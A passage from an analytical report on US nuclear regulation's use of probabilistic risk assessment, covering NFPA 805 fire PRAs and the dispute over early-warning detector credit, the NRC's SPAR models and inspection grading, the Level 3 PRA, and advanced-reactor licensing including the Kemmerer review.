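The NRC chose Shearon Harris in North Carolina and Oconee in South Carolina as pilots in 2005, and both licensees applied in May 2008. The applications were 600 to 800 pages long and relied on thousands of calculations kept on site. The NRC's *NFPA 805 Pilot License Amendment Request Review Schedule Update* lists two supplements from Harris before the audit. Oconee sent the second part of its application five months after the first, and the NRC did not complete its acceptance review until February 2009, according to its November 2010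 update. The NRC approved both requests in 2010.

Applications bunched together because other licensees were waiting for lessons from the pilots and the NRC kept extending the period of relief from penalties. The NRC's *Interim Enforcement Policy for Certain Fire Protection Issues* (2011) recounts that the agency had first expected about 16 applications in 2007, and by 2011 expected about 23 by the end of June. Commissioner William Magwood wrote that staff had underestimated how complex the requests were. With the resources then assigned, they would not finish reviewing the applications due in 2011 and 2012 until the end of 2019.

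The staff proposed adding people and spreading out the applications. The Commission agreed in Vietti-Cook (2011), *Staff Requirements*, and told staff to aim to finish each review in about a year once they had completed the first group. A second staff paper, SECY-11-0061, proposed matching changes to enforcement policy, which the Commission approved that June, according to Vietti-Cook. The NRC would receive about seven applications by July 2011, ten more in each of the next two years, and the rest by July 2014. A licensee that missed its date would lose its protection from penalties.

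Magwood objected to how the staff proposed to find extra people to speed up the NRC's reviews. The staff had suggested delaying work on fire PRA methods and a fire database, and disrupting experiments on spurious operation at Sandia National Laboratories. This would have slowed research that could settle the questions reviewers were arguing about.

The reviews still took much longer than a year, while the median licence amendment takes about ten months. Point Beach in Wisconsin applied in June 2013 and got its approval in September 2016, after sending 12 supplements. By October 2016 the NRC had approved 20 applications besides the pilots and was reviewing six more. It had turned away the first application for one unit at Arkansas Nuclear One, and Prairie Island's owner had withdrawn and resubmitted its application.

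The last plant on the 2016 schedule, Hatch in Georgia, applied in April 2018, according to Southern Nuclear's *Response to Request for Additional Information Regarding License Amendment Request for Transition*. Even then, the NRC's numbered questions about the PRA went up to at least 18, which Southern Nuclear answered in *Response to PRA RAI 03 and 18*. The NRC approved the application 26 months after it was filed, in *Edwin I. Hatch Nuclear Plant, Unit Nos. 1 and 2* (2020).

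The NRC blamed part of the delay on a shortage of fire PRA experts, whom licensees needed both to build the models and to peer review them. New methods were the other main problem.

### Methods that arrived with the applications

Licensees were building fire PRAs while the rules for judging them were still changing. The pilot plants applied before the NRC had endorsed a fire PRA standard. When analysts found the methods in NUREG/CR-6850 too crude or too pessimistic, they proposed refinements. The NRC first saw some of these in licence applications, and peer reviewers had no agreed test for new methods at the time.

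In 2006 the NRC set up a "frequently asked questions" process, in which staff and an industry task force met monthly to settle disputed points. Staff published their answers in memos that other plants could use before the NRC formally revised its guidance. The industry also set up its own task force to review new fire methods. Both saved reviewers from starting again at each plant, but a bad answer could also spread to many plants.

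### Credit for very early smoke detection

One answer, FAQ 08-0046, concerned detectors that sample air from an electrical cabinet for traces of overheating before any flames appear. Telephone companies already used them widely. NUREG/CR-6850 let analysts assume that a detector inside the cabinet gave the crew five extra minutes. In the cabinet example, those five minutes reduce the chance of failing to control the fire from 0.38 to 0.23, a factor of 1.6.

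EPRI proposed much more credit in December 2008, before it and the NRC had finished their joint work on the question. Klein (2009), in *Closure of National Fire Protection Association 805 Frequently Asked Question 08-0046*, set out the NRC's interim position, with these values:

| What has to happen | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| The detector gives an alert | 0.01 |
| Someone finds the cabinet before flames appear and posts a trained fire watch | 0.01 |
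| The fire watch controls the fire | 0.001 |

If either of the first two steps fails, the ordinary figure of 0.38 applies. The overall chance of cable damage is 0.01 × 0.38 + 0.99 × (0.01 × 0.38 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 0.0085, which is 44 times lower than without the detector.

Klein attached conditions. The fire watch had to stay at the cabinet until someone had fixed the problem, and the human error figure assumed at least an hour's warning. EPRI had wanted the standard credit extended to 480-volt cabinets and rotating machinery, but the NRC refused. The NRC also gave no automatic credit for cutting the power to the failing part, because a technician might have to search through several drawings to find the right switch.

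The calculation is very sensitive to an assumption that is not in the table. Analysts who had checked that a low-voltage cabinet contained no parts that fail quickly could assume that every fire in it would give early warning. Klein gave the example of a cabinet with 25 relays, a fan and a motor-driven timer. The fan and timer can fail quickly, so the detector provides no benefit for 2 of the 27 parts, or 7.4%. This alone reduces the improvement from a factor of 44 to about 10.

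The credit depended heavily on how long the warning period lasts, and Klein acknowledged that there was little useful data on this.

### The tests and the argument over them

Raymond Gallucci, a fire PRA engineer at the NRC, set out his objections in a 2016 dissent. By his account, Harris wanted to credit the detectors with reducing risk by a factor of 100 in an important location. EPRI's report supported a factor of up to 167, while Gallucci's team, using a manufacturer's test results, thought it could justify at most 10. NRC managers then gave the question to other staff, who relied heavily on EPRI's report and arrived at a maximum of 50. Harris could then complete its transition without considering other modifications there.

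This is only Gallucci's side of the story, and he had lost the argument. But his concern about the numbers doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He calculated how much higher the fire risk would be if the right factor were 1.6, as in the original method, instead of 50. If cabinet fires made up 6% of a plant's calculated fire risk, and all of them got the credit, the total would be 2.7 times higher than reported. If they made up 60%, it would be 18 times higher. These are worst cases, since a plant would probably not have such detectors in every cabinet.

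The NRC had meanwhile commissioned tests, which Taylor, Cooper and colleagues (2016) reported in *Determining the Effectiveness, Limitations, and Operator Response for Very Early Warning Fire Detection Systems*. Researchers heated wires, circuit boards and terminal blocks inside cabinets over 15 minutes to 4 hours and compared the new detectors with ordinary ones. Detectors inside the cabinets gave the earliest warning, but performance varied widely with ventilation and what was burning, and the length of the warning remained "uncertain and highly variable".

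Gallucci took from this work an estimate that 72% of fires in low-voltage cabinets, and half of those in other cabinets, could give warning before flames appeared. Using 72% in the cabinet example, with Klein's other values unchanged, reduces the benefit from a factor of 44 to 3.4.

Both Gallucci and the industry disliked the method that Taylor and colleagues based on the tests. Gallucci thought it was still too generous. For some cabinets it used the suppression record of control-room fires, which people put out in about 3 minutes on average, and it assumed that the fire watch would wait as long as necessary. His own calculation gave a factor of about 5 for low-voltage cabinets and 3 for others.

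The industry thought the new method was too harsh. In *Industry Response to the July 1, 2016 Letter*, Anderson (2016) objected to the NRC's plan to retire the interim position that month. An industry trial had found that the new method did not match operating experience. She warned that licensees would be less likely to install and maintain the detectors if they got little credit for them, even though both sides agreed that the detectors improved safety.

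This worry about incentives is reasonable, but it isn't evidence for a larger number. The NRC replied in its *Response to Letter Regarding Industry Tabletop Pilot Exercise of Draft NUREG-2180* that the industry had provided nothing that changed the results. It declined to have an expert panel estimate the warning period, because it preferred data to judgement and because different estimates would hardly change the new method's result. It did clarify how a plant could get credit for cutting the power, if the licensee analysed the human actions in detail.

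The argument continued in 2017, when NEI sought a "more realistic treatment" of the detectors in a proposal titled *Incipient Detection for Fire Prevention and Early Suppression*, with Harris as the contact plant. In May 2024 the NRC and EPRI published a supplement to the 2016 report, covering newer methods for modeling how cabinet fires grow and how crews put them out.

### Do fire PRAs overstate risk?

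The industry complained more broadly that fire PRAs combined too many pessimistic assumptions and predicted more damage than plants had experienced. The multiplication in the cabinet example shows how this could happen. The NRC accepted part of the criticism, worked with EPRI on more realistic models of fire growth, and pointed licensees to newer heat release estimates for electrical cabinets.

But better data did not always lower the estimated risk. According to Gallucci, the older suppression data for welding fires, where a fire watch is already present, implied that these fires took an average of about 5 minutes to put out. The 2014 update raised this to 9.3 minutes. Judging by later tests, the credit given for detectors was also too optimistic. A fire PRA can therefore overstate the risk from one cabinet and understate the risk from the next, so applying a general discount to the total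 would be a mistake.

Core-damage accidents are too rare to settle the dispute, but records of smaller fires can show how often cabinet fires reach nearby cables and how long crews take to put the fires out.

### What the transition achieved

The commissioners disagreed about NFPA 805's value for safety. Jaczko wrote that at Harris and Oconee the new rule "does improve overall reactor safety". Magwood thought that the old rules already protected the public adequately, and that the new rule's main benefit was saving licensees from expensive changes to equipment or procedures.

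Taylor and colleagues reported that many plants moving to NFPA 805 had installed early-warning detectors or planned to, often because they expected the detectors to reduce the calculated risk. Some licensees also found and dealt with old violations. But the rule let licensees justify leaving other violations in place, so a count of modifications would not show how much safer the plants became.

The risk results could also make the NRC stricter. *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*, a set of slides critical of the agency, quotes the NRC's refusal to give the licensee Duke two more years to comply. The NRC objected that the increase in core damage frequency was about four times the maximum it would accept even at a plant with very low total risk. Under the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174, that increase would be about 4 in 100,000 per year.

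Starting before the methods were ready had benefits. It gave licensees a reason to pay for fire PRAs, which they could later use for other requests, and it gave the NRC and EPRI specific questions to test. Waiting for settled methods might have taken a very long time, since the NRC was still revising the treatment of these detectors in 2024.

The drawback was that some approvals depended on provisional numbers. The NRC approved Harris in 2010, based partly on a detector credit that it moved to retire six years later. Klein had told licensees to update their models if the detectors did worse than expected, but had not said whether a plant would then have to make the modifications that the credit had let it avoid. The NRC's *NFPA 805 Fire PRA Update Process* shows that in 2016 the industry and the NRC were still discussing when licensees should consider new methods and data. A regulator that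 accepts an unsettled method should decide what licensees must do if the method changes, and should do so before the first approval, while the licensee still needs its agreement.

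## Risk models that the regulator builds itself

The NRC has its own risk model of every operating US plant, so its staff don't have to rely entirely on the licensee's PRA. They use these Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models mostly after something has gone wrong, to work out how serious it was.

### What the models contain

Idaho National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, builds the models for the NRC. They run on a program called SAPHIRE. *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-on Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Version 8* (Smith and Wood, 2011) explains that the program can carry out a complete PRA on a personal computer. The NRC pays for SAPHIRE, and other federal agencies such as NASA also use it.

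Like a licensee's PRA, a SPAR model has event trees and fault trees for a particular plant. But SPAR models all share the same structure and naming rules, and normally use industry-average failure rates. An analyst who knows one model can therefore work with another, or study the same question across many plants at once.

Coyne (2024) counts 67 SPAR models in *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities*. All of them cover internal hazards, high winds and earthquakes, but only 23 cover fires. The NRC was updating six models a year and planned to raise this to twelve. At six a year, updating all 67 would take about 11 years, whereas NEI advises licensees to update their PRAs at least every three years. Analysts also make smaller changes to a model when they need it for a particular event.

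The NRC's 2015 report *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models* says that the fault trees in these SPAR models are generally less detailed than those in a licensee's model. But some SPAR models treat common-cause failures, support systems and losses of grid power with more sophistication than licensees' models do.

When NRC staff update a SPAR model, they compare its CDF, leading cut sets and most important components with the licensee's, if the licensee volunteers its results. In 2010, NRC staff and industry experts reviewed two representative models against the ASME/ANS standard. They praised the structure and suggested improvements, and the NRC finished the high-priority improvements in August 2015. But the agency maintains SPAR models under a separate quality-assurance programme, not under Regulatory Guide 1.200, which it expects PRAs that support licence changes to follow.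 That programme may be enough for ranking events by seriousness, but it gives licensees a fair objection when a SPAR result contradicts a peer-reviewed PRA.

### Grading inspection findings

When inspectors find that a licensee has done something wrong, the NRC grades the finding by how much it increased risk. For findings that affect core damage, the colours correspond to these increases in CDF, averaged over a year:

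| Colour | Increase in CDF per year | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in a million | Very low |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Low to moderate |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Substantial |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | High |

Inspectors can grade many findings Green by answering a list of screening questions. If a finding needs closer study, an NRC risk analyst changes the SPAR model to represent the fault and calculates the increase in risk. The fault's duration matters as much as its severity. A broken pump that raises the CDF by 2 in 100,000 per year would produce a Yellow finding if it stayed broken for a year, but a White one if it was fixed after three months.

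### The cracked fuel pipe at V.C. Summer

On 2 November 2022, operators at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina were running an emergency diesel generator for a 24-hour test when a fuel pipe began to leak. The leak grew over several hours, and they stopped the engine. A crack had spread 140 degrees around the pipe. Fuel pipes or fittings on the plant's two diesels had also cracked in 2003, 2014 and 2020, and each time the licensee replaced the broken part without correcting the underlying weakness.

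In October 2023, the NRC graded the finding as preliminary Yellow. NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* (2023) describes an analysis covering 162 days, or 0.44 years. To reach Yellow over that period, the defect had to raise the CDF by at least 2.3 in 100,000 per year. Most of the risk came from fires that cut off the normal power supply. Such a fire would lead to core damage only if the other diesel also failed and the crew could neither restore power from another source nor control a steam-driven pump after the batteries ran out.

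The licensee, Dominion Energy, could respond in writing or ask for a public conference. It sent the NRC its *Regulatory Conference Supporting Documentation* (2023) on 31 October, and the NRC (2023) scheduled the conference for 13 November. The disputed assumption was how long the damaged diesel would have kept running. Newsday (2023) reported that the agency lowered the grade to White after Dominion showed the diesel could still have run for six hours in an emergency.

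Six hours of diesel operation can make a big difference to the risk. Suppose the plant's batteries last four hours, and the chance that the power is still out halves every three hours. If the diesel fails immediately, the crew has four hours to restore power and about a 40% chance of failing to do so. If the diesel runs for six hours first, the crew has ten hours and the chance of failure falls to about 10%. An increase in CDF of 20 in a million would then become 5 in a million, enough to turn a Yellow finding White. These numbers are illustrative, but the engineering question about the pipe mattered more here than any difference between the two sides' fault trees.

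The NRC announced the final grade on 28 December, 12 weeks after the preliminary one and almost 14 months after the leak (NRC, 2023). Dominion still received a notice of violation, but avoided the more extensive inspections that can follow a Yellow finding. The formal dispute took up much of both sides' time, and estimates of the disputed increase in risk depended largely on evidence that Dominion was best placed to collect.

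### Events that came close to an accident

SPAR models also support the NRC's accident precursor programme, in which analysts review events at operating plants to assess how close each came to core damage. The NRC set up the programme in 1979 on the advice of the Lewis Committee, partly because nobody knew whether the Reactor Safety Study had included all the important accident sequences.

If something has upset the plant, the analyst treats the upset as certain and calculates the chance that it would have led to core damage. In the two-pump example, losing feedwater has about a 6 in a million chance of leading to core damage if neither pump has failed. If one pump has also failed for an unknown reason, the other has about a 6% chance of failing, and the chance of core damage rises to 6 in 10,000. If equipment was broken but no upset occurred, the analyst calculates how much the probability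 of core damage increased while the equipment was out of action.

The NRC counts an equipment failure or degradation as a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least 1 in a million. The threshold for an upset can be higher, depending on the plant. The NRC reports any precursor of at least 1 in 1,000 to Congress.

Licensees filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Analysts screened out 141 and studied the other 24. Nine of those were precursors, and an inspection finding revealed a tenth that no event report had covered.

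The programme also covers events for which the licensee wasn't to blame. After a diesel generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 2023, the NRC first proposed a serious inspection finding, but stopped grading it after concluding that it could not attribute the failure to poor performance by the licensee. Precursor analysts still calculated that the failure had added 10 in a million to the probability of core damage at one reactor and 5 in a million at the other.

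The NRC now uses the precursor record to justify fewer inspections. King (2026), the agency's executive director, reported in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that the yearly number of precursors had fallen by about 60% since 2000, and also cited fewer sudden reactor shutdowns and fewer serious findings. In March 2026 the Commission adopted a smaller programme which, with related changes, cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). That cut would reduce the 2,012 hours a year that the NRC had planned for a typical two-reactor site to about 1,250.

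The fall in precursors is evidence that plants have improved, but it doesn't show how much inspection they need. Hunter found no significant trend in either the number of precursors or their total risk between 2015 and 2024, so much of the improvement may have come before 2015. Two of the 74 precursors in that period, both losses of grid power, made up about 65% of the total risk. Halving the number of other precursors would have reduced the total by less than a fifth. Hunter also counted 16 precursors involving diesel failures in the latest three years, matching the three-year record.

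### How independent the models are

SPAR analysts depend on the licensee for information about how the plant is built and run, and sometimes for part of the model. By 2015, the NRC had built fire models for Vogtle, Shearon Harris, D.C. Cook and V.C. Summer. It took the Vogtle model from the PRA that the licensee had built to meet NFPA 805, and appears to have done the same for the other three. Licensees' fire PRAs contain thousands of sequences, so the NRC's modellers combined similar ones to keep the number manageable.

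The fire sequences behind the preliminary Yellow finding at V.C. Summer therefore probably came at least partly from the licensee's own analysis. If a cable had been missing from that analysis, it could easily have been missing from the NRC's model too.

The failure data are also not fully independent of the industry. The NRC and Idaho National Laboratory do their own analysis, but one of their key sources is an industry database. Pooling records from many plants protects the model from one licensee's optimistic counting, but it can also hide a plant with unusually unreliable equipment unless the analyst replaces the average with that plant's own figures.

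Other parts of the model provide a better check. The NRC runs its own simulations of how quickly a reactor would overheat, which it can use to test success criteria. Some of these simulations have confirmed the criteria in SPAR models, and others have supported changing them. NRC analysts also decide for themselves how to model common-cause failure, which some licensees handled badly in the Individual Plant Examinations.

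Comparing SPAR models with licensees' PRAs can reveal mistakes in either one, but it may also make them more alike. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the NRC and EPRI have worked together on the modelling issues that most affect CDF in both sets of models, including failures of support systems and losses of grid power. The NRC has since added the joint method for support systems to all its SPAR models. This probably improved the models, but it also makes agreement between a SPAR model and a licensee's PRA weaker evidence that both are right.

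Some people in the industry say that SPAR models overstate risk. NRC staff told the agency's Inspector General that leaving out detail doesn't necessarily make a model overstate risk, and that the two sides' results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about the event. The V.C. Summer case fits that explanation, but one case isn't enough to tell whether SPAR results are generally too high.

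### What it takes to build a complete model

SPAR models leave out much of what could go wrong at a nuclear site. In September 2011, six months after the Fukushima accident began, the Commission told its staff to build a Level 3 PRA, which also estimates harm off site. It would cover two reactors, their spent fuel pools and dry storage casks, and every hazard and operating state. The last such studies the NRC had sponsored, more than 20 years earlier, did not cover spent fuel or accidents at several reactors at once.

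Work began in 2012, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC seeks public comment on PRA project*. The NRC chose the site of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which its later reports call the "reference" site. Staff published 21 draft reports before releasing a draft summary in May 2026, almost 15 years after the Commission's order. The NRC's *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)* (2026) says the summary completes the project. The reviewers included the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards and the owners' group for pressurised-water reactors, so industry experts helped review the regulator's model.

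In 2015, the NRC slowed its development of SPAR models for fires and external hazards, partly because it needed staff for the Level 3 study. It also made major updates to only six SPAR models that year, instead of the intended 10 to 12, because its resources were limited.

Even so, staff had to simplify the hardest part, adding up the risk from the whole site. Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, explain that "limited time and resources" restricted them to one example of an accident affecting the two reactors and the fuel pools. They chose a large earthquake after which these would all need the same portable pumps, water and operators. The crew would have about 10 hours to add water to the pools and 22 hours to start cooling the containments. The pools could go days without added water after a weaker earthquake, while the crew could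 not save them after a much stronger one.

The combinations of releases that Cooper and colleagues analysed have a total frequency of about 3 in 100 million per year. They judged the risk from these combinations to be much smaller than the risk from the reactors or the pools considered separately. But the pools could make the consequences much worse. In the combination with the highest total radiation dose to people within 50 miles, 72% of the dose came from the pools, which a PRA that stops at core damage would not show.

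The model describes the site as it was in 2012 and includes portable FLEX equipment only in a separate calculation. Anderson (2026), writing for NEI in *Industry Comments on NRC Draft Report*, said that FLEX had roughly halved core damage frequency, though that depends on the uncertain credit given for crews deploying it. Anderson also argued that the study showed large safety margins and gave the NRC no reason to require Level 3 PRAs from existing plants.

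The study shows that a regulator can build a nearly complete model of a site, but doing this for every plant would be hard. By the time the NRC finished, its description of the plant was 14 years old.

### Whether to use the licensee's model instead

A licensee's PRA is usually more detailed than the SPAR model of the same plant, and peer reviewers have checked it. It may also cover fires where the SPAR model doesn't. In January 2017, one licensee asked the NRC to use the licensee's PRA to grade findings whenever the two models' results differed significantly and the licensee's peer-reviewed model was more detailed.

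The NRC had considered switching the year before, because managers were worried about the cost of maintaining SPAR models. NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (2017) reports estimates from two NRC offices:

| Estimate | Keeping SPAR models | Using licensees' models |
|---|---|---|
| Research office | $3.0 million in 2017 | $7.9 million to switch, then $3.2 million a year |
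| Reactor regulation office, for 2019 | $5.4 million | $6.5–16.9 million |
| Reactor regulation office, for 2025 | $4.5 million | $4.9–6.6 million |

If the NRC switched to licensees' models, its analysts would need new software and training, because licensees use at least four different software packages. They would also lose the common structure that lets them study many plants quickly. The cost estimates were rough, partly because licensees were reluctant to share cost data. The two offices had also failed to coordinate their work, and the Inspector General told the NRC to document its conclusions properly, with reliable figures. Still, neither estimate suggested that switching would save money.

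Industry representatives preferred to send the NRC their results and keep the models. The NRC rejected this because it would have had to rely on results it had not independently verified. The NRC dropped the idea of running licensees' models for operating reactors because of the cost and the industry's lack of interest.

The NRC was right to keep its own models, although they are only partly independent. Their main advantage is that staff can change an assumption and see the effect without asking the licensee to do the calculation. Running copies of the licensees' PRAs would allow this too, but staff would have to learn dozens of models built in different ways. In a serious dispute, it makes sense to compare the two models to find which assumption makes their results differ.

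SPAR models could become more useful if the NRC lets licensees approve more of their own changes. Coyne reports plans to add a tool to SAPHIRE that could help staff check the repair deadlines licensees calculate under TSTF-505.

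## Risk models for reactors with no operating history

The developer of a new type of reactor may use its PRA to decide which accidents the design must withstand and which equipment needs the strictest quality control. If the PRA omits an accident, the design may therefore not protect against it. An operating plant whose PRA is wrong still has the pumps, barriers and safety margins that the deterministic rules required.

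Reviewers also have much less to check the model against. They can't walk through an unbuilt plant or look up failure records for pumps that have never run. Even core damage frequency may not apply, because its usual definition involves the core losing its water cover, and many new designs are cooled by liquid sodium, molten salt or gas. The PRAs for these designs therefore go on to estimate radiation doses off site.

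### Using a PRA to choose the accidents

The main method for doing this came from the Licensing Modernization Project, which US utilities led with support from the Department of Energy. NEI's *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019), known as NEI 18-04, describes the method. The NRC endorsed a revised version in June 2020, with clarifications but no significant exceptions, in its *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based Methodology* (2020), or Regulatory Guide 1.233.

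Regulators had drawn up their standard lists of accidents for water-cooled reactors. NEI 18-04 replaces the lists with a procedure:

1. Engineers propose a first set of accidents, using judgement and experience with earlier reactors.
2. They build a PRA, which starts out coarse and gains detail as the design develops.
3. They group similar accident sequences and sort the groups by average frequency.
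4. They plot each group's frequency and radiation dose on a chart and compare it with a target line.
5. They work out which safety functions keep the doses acceptable, and choose the equipment that will perform them. This equipment becomes "safety-related".
6. They analyse the more likely accidents again, assuming that only the safety-related equipment works. These versions are the design basis accidents.
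7. They check the plant's total risk and its defence in depth, then repeat the steps when the design changes.

The chart uses the dose, in rem, that a person at the site boundary would receive in the 30 days after a release begins. The average American receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources.

| Category | Average frequency per plant per year | Target dose |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | Above 1 in 100 | 1 rem, or less for events more frequent than 1 in 10 |
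| Design basis event | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | Rises from 1 to 25 rem as events get rarer |
| Beyond design basis event | 5 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 | Rises from 25 to 750 rem as events get rarer |

NEI describes the target as a reference for judging margins, not a pass mark. The frequencies are for a whole plant, which may have several reactors, so analysts have to consider accidents that affect more than one reactor. PRAs of existing plants often left out such accidents.

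### One event on the chart

Suppose a reactor's main coolant pumps stop once every ten years. A powered system then removes the heat, but it fails 1% of the time. Its backup is a passive system that relies on the natural circulation of coolant and air, and the analyst estimates that this fails once in 1,000 attempts. The doses here are illustrative:

| What happens after the pumps stop | Frequency per year | Dose | Target dose at that frequency |
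|---|---|---|---|
| The powered system works | 1 in 10 | None | 1 rem |
| The powered system fails and the passive system works | 1 in 1,000 | 2 rem | 5 rem |
| Both systems fail | 1 in a million | 100 rem | About 480 rem |

Both scales on the chart are logarithmic, so a frequency of 1 in 1,000 is halfway between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. The target there is the square root of 1 × 25, or 5 rem.

All three outcomes meet the target. The designer could make the passive system safety-related and apply lighter requirements to the powered one. In the matching design basis accident, the powered system gets no credit, and the passive system has to keep the dose within the NRC's 25 rem limit, which it does easily.

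But this depends on the passive system's estimated failure rate. For a dose of 100 rem, the target line is at a frequency of about 1.1 in 100,000 per year. The third outcome would reach that line if the passive system failed in a little over 1% of attempts instead of 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 tests without a failure, which isn't realistic for a full-size cooling system. A passive system can also fail without anything breaking, if the natural flow is weaker than the engineers calculated. So most of the evidence has to come from experiments that check the computer models.

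Estimates for very rare accidents also determine which ones count as licensing basis events, because that category excludes accidents with a frequency below 5 in 10 million per year. Analysts still check the excluded accidents for "cliff edges", where slightly worse conditions would cause a much larger release, but the chart sets no target dose for them.

NEI partly allows for poor data by applying this cut-off to the 95th percentile of the estimated frequency. Suppose an accident has an average frequency of 1.5 in 10 million. If the analyst uses an error factor of 10, the 95th percentile is 5.6 in 10 million and the accident stays in. With an error factor of 3, it is 3.6 in 10 million and the accident drops out. The rule is sensible, but it lets an analyst exclude an accident by claiming more certainty than the evidence allows.

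### A standard and a guide still on trial

ASME and ANS issued a separate PRA standard for these reactors, RA-S-1.4, in February 2021. It has two capability categories and covers accident sequences, the release of radioactive material, and the resulting doses.

*Performance of PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME/ANS Advanced Non-LWR PRA Standard* (NEI 20-09, 2020) adapts NEI's peer review procedure to advanced non-light-water reactors. Reviewers can examine a PRA at different stages of design, and the scope of the review should match a specific version of the design. Some requirements, such as those for walking through the plant, don't apply before it is built. The developer assesses its own PRA before the peer review, as operators of existing plants do.

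The NRC endorsed both documents in March 2022 in *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities*, known as Regulatory Guide 1.247. The guide serves the same purpose for non-light-water reactors as Regulatory Guide 1.200 does for existing plants.

The NRC issued the guide for a two-year trial. The agency said its staff extended the trial in early 2024 partly to get more experience with peer reviews. Revision 1, also a trial version, followed in August 2026 with minimal changes. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026) says the remaining technical issues "are best resolved by continuing to test the guide against actual applications".

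The new trial period lasts three years from the end of public comments in October 2026, so the guide may be in trial use for more than seven years. Regulatory Guide 1.200 was in trial use for about three years. The delay makes sense, because the NRC has had few real applications to learn from. But it leaves developers making expensive design decisions under guidance that the NRC may still change.

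### What can wait until the plant is built

A developer can apply first for a construction permit and later for an operating licence. The NRC sets out what a PRA needs at the first stage in NRC's *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive Content-of-Application Methodology to Inform the Licensing Basis* (2024), or Regulatory Guide 1.253:

| Subject | Enough for a construction permit | Expected for an operating licence |
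|---|---|---|
| Hazards in the PRA model | Internal events | All hazards |
| Operating states | Reactor producing power | All states, including shutdown |
| Radioactive sources | The reactor | All sources on site |
| What the model represents | The preliminary design | The plant as built |
| Checking | Self-assessment, with peer review optional | All the applicable positions in Regulatory Guide 1.247 |

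At the first stage, the developer still has to search for every hazard. It can deal with hazards outside the model by showing that they are negligible, doing a simpler analysis, or designing the plant to withstand an earthquake or flood of a chosen severity. The NRC accepts the lower capability category for many requirements, including several on failure data and human error.

This seems reasonable for an unfinished design, since a detailed fire PRA needs cable routes that nobody has drawn yet. Making peer review optional is harder to justify, because the first PRA shapes the choice of safety equipment. A developer that skips peer review may face a deeper review by NRC staff, but it also might not learn of a serious modelling mistake until it has ordered the equipment.

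### The review of Kemmerer

TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build Kemmerer Unit 1 in Wyoming, the first power reactor to use the new method. In its Natrium design, the core sits in a pool of liquid sodium, and the plant stores heat in molten salt so that it can vary its output.

NRC staff began the review in May 2024 and first aimed to finish in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Final safety evaluation completed for Wyoming advanced reactor*. During the review they asked for more PRA documentation, the trade magazine POWER reported. They finished on 1 December 2025. The NRC said it aimed to decide such applications within 18 months (NRC, 2025). The Commission authorised the permit in March 2026 (NRC, 2026).

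A draft chapter of the staff's evaluation, NRC's *Integrated Evaluations*, compares the PRA results with three limits on the plant's total risk:

- The dose at the site boundary should exceed 0.1 rem no more than once a year.
- The average risk of prompt death for people within one mile should not exceed 5 in 10 million per year.
- The average risk of fatal cancer for people within ten miles should not exceed 2 in a million per year.

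TerraPower reported large margins to all three, but its figures covered only internal events and were averages without uncertainty ranges. The staff accepted them because the margins were large and the design was at an early stage. They also noted that TerraPower had made cautious assumptions, such as giving no credit for emergency measures to protect the public.

TerraPower included some accidents below the frequency cut-off, which the method didn't require. For those in which sodium boils, it assumed that the boiling would stay local, and acknowledged that this might understate the risk. The staff reasoned that including these accidents still gave them more information than leaving them out. That is fair when comparing totals, but it doesn't establish how bad widespread boiling would be.

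The most important omission was the "core disruptive accident", which designers of earlier sodium-cooled reactors had considered. If the reactor fails to shut down, fuel can melt and move into an arrangement that speeds up the chain reaction. The resulting burst of energy could force sodium out of the reactor vessel. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2025) explains that TerraPower left this accident out of its safety case and plans to show at the operating licence stage that it isn't credible.

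TerraPower supports this with physical arguments as well as a low calculated frequency. The reactor has two different mechanisms for inserting its control rods, and its power tends to fall as the core heats up. Its metal fuel also stores less energy than the oxide fuel in many earlier designs and is less likely to speed up the reaction if it melts.

The frequency alone would be weak evidence. Suppose something requires a shutdown once a year, and each of two shutdown systems fails once in 10,000 attempts. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 100 million years, a frequency far below the cut-off. If 1% of each system's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in a million years, a frequency above the cut-off. Nobody can measure that 1% before the plant has run, and probably not for a long time afterwards.

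TerraPower also wants to contain radioactive material with several barriers rather than one low-leakage structure whose characteristics are fixed in advance. It would choose the barriers by calculating how much material would escape in the accidents it considers. The design would allow more leakage than earlier sodium-cooled reactors, and some outer barriers would not be safety-related. If TerraPower is wrong to exclude the core disruptive accident, it may also have chosen the wrong barriers.

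The committee thought it reasonable to expect that TerraPower could justify both decisions later, and supported the permit. It also agreed that TerraPower should reconsider the classification of an interlock that stops more than one control rod from being withdrawn at once. The interlock isn't classified as safety-related, yet the safety analysis assumes that only one rod can be withdrawn at a time. For the operating licence, the committee wants to see the completed PRA, tests of the natural circulation models and an account of the uncertainties.

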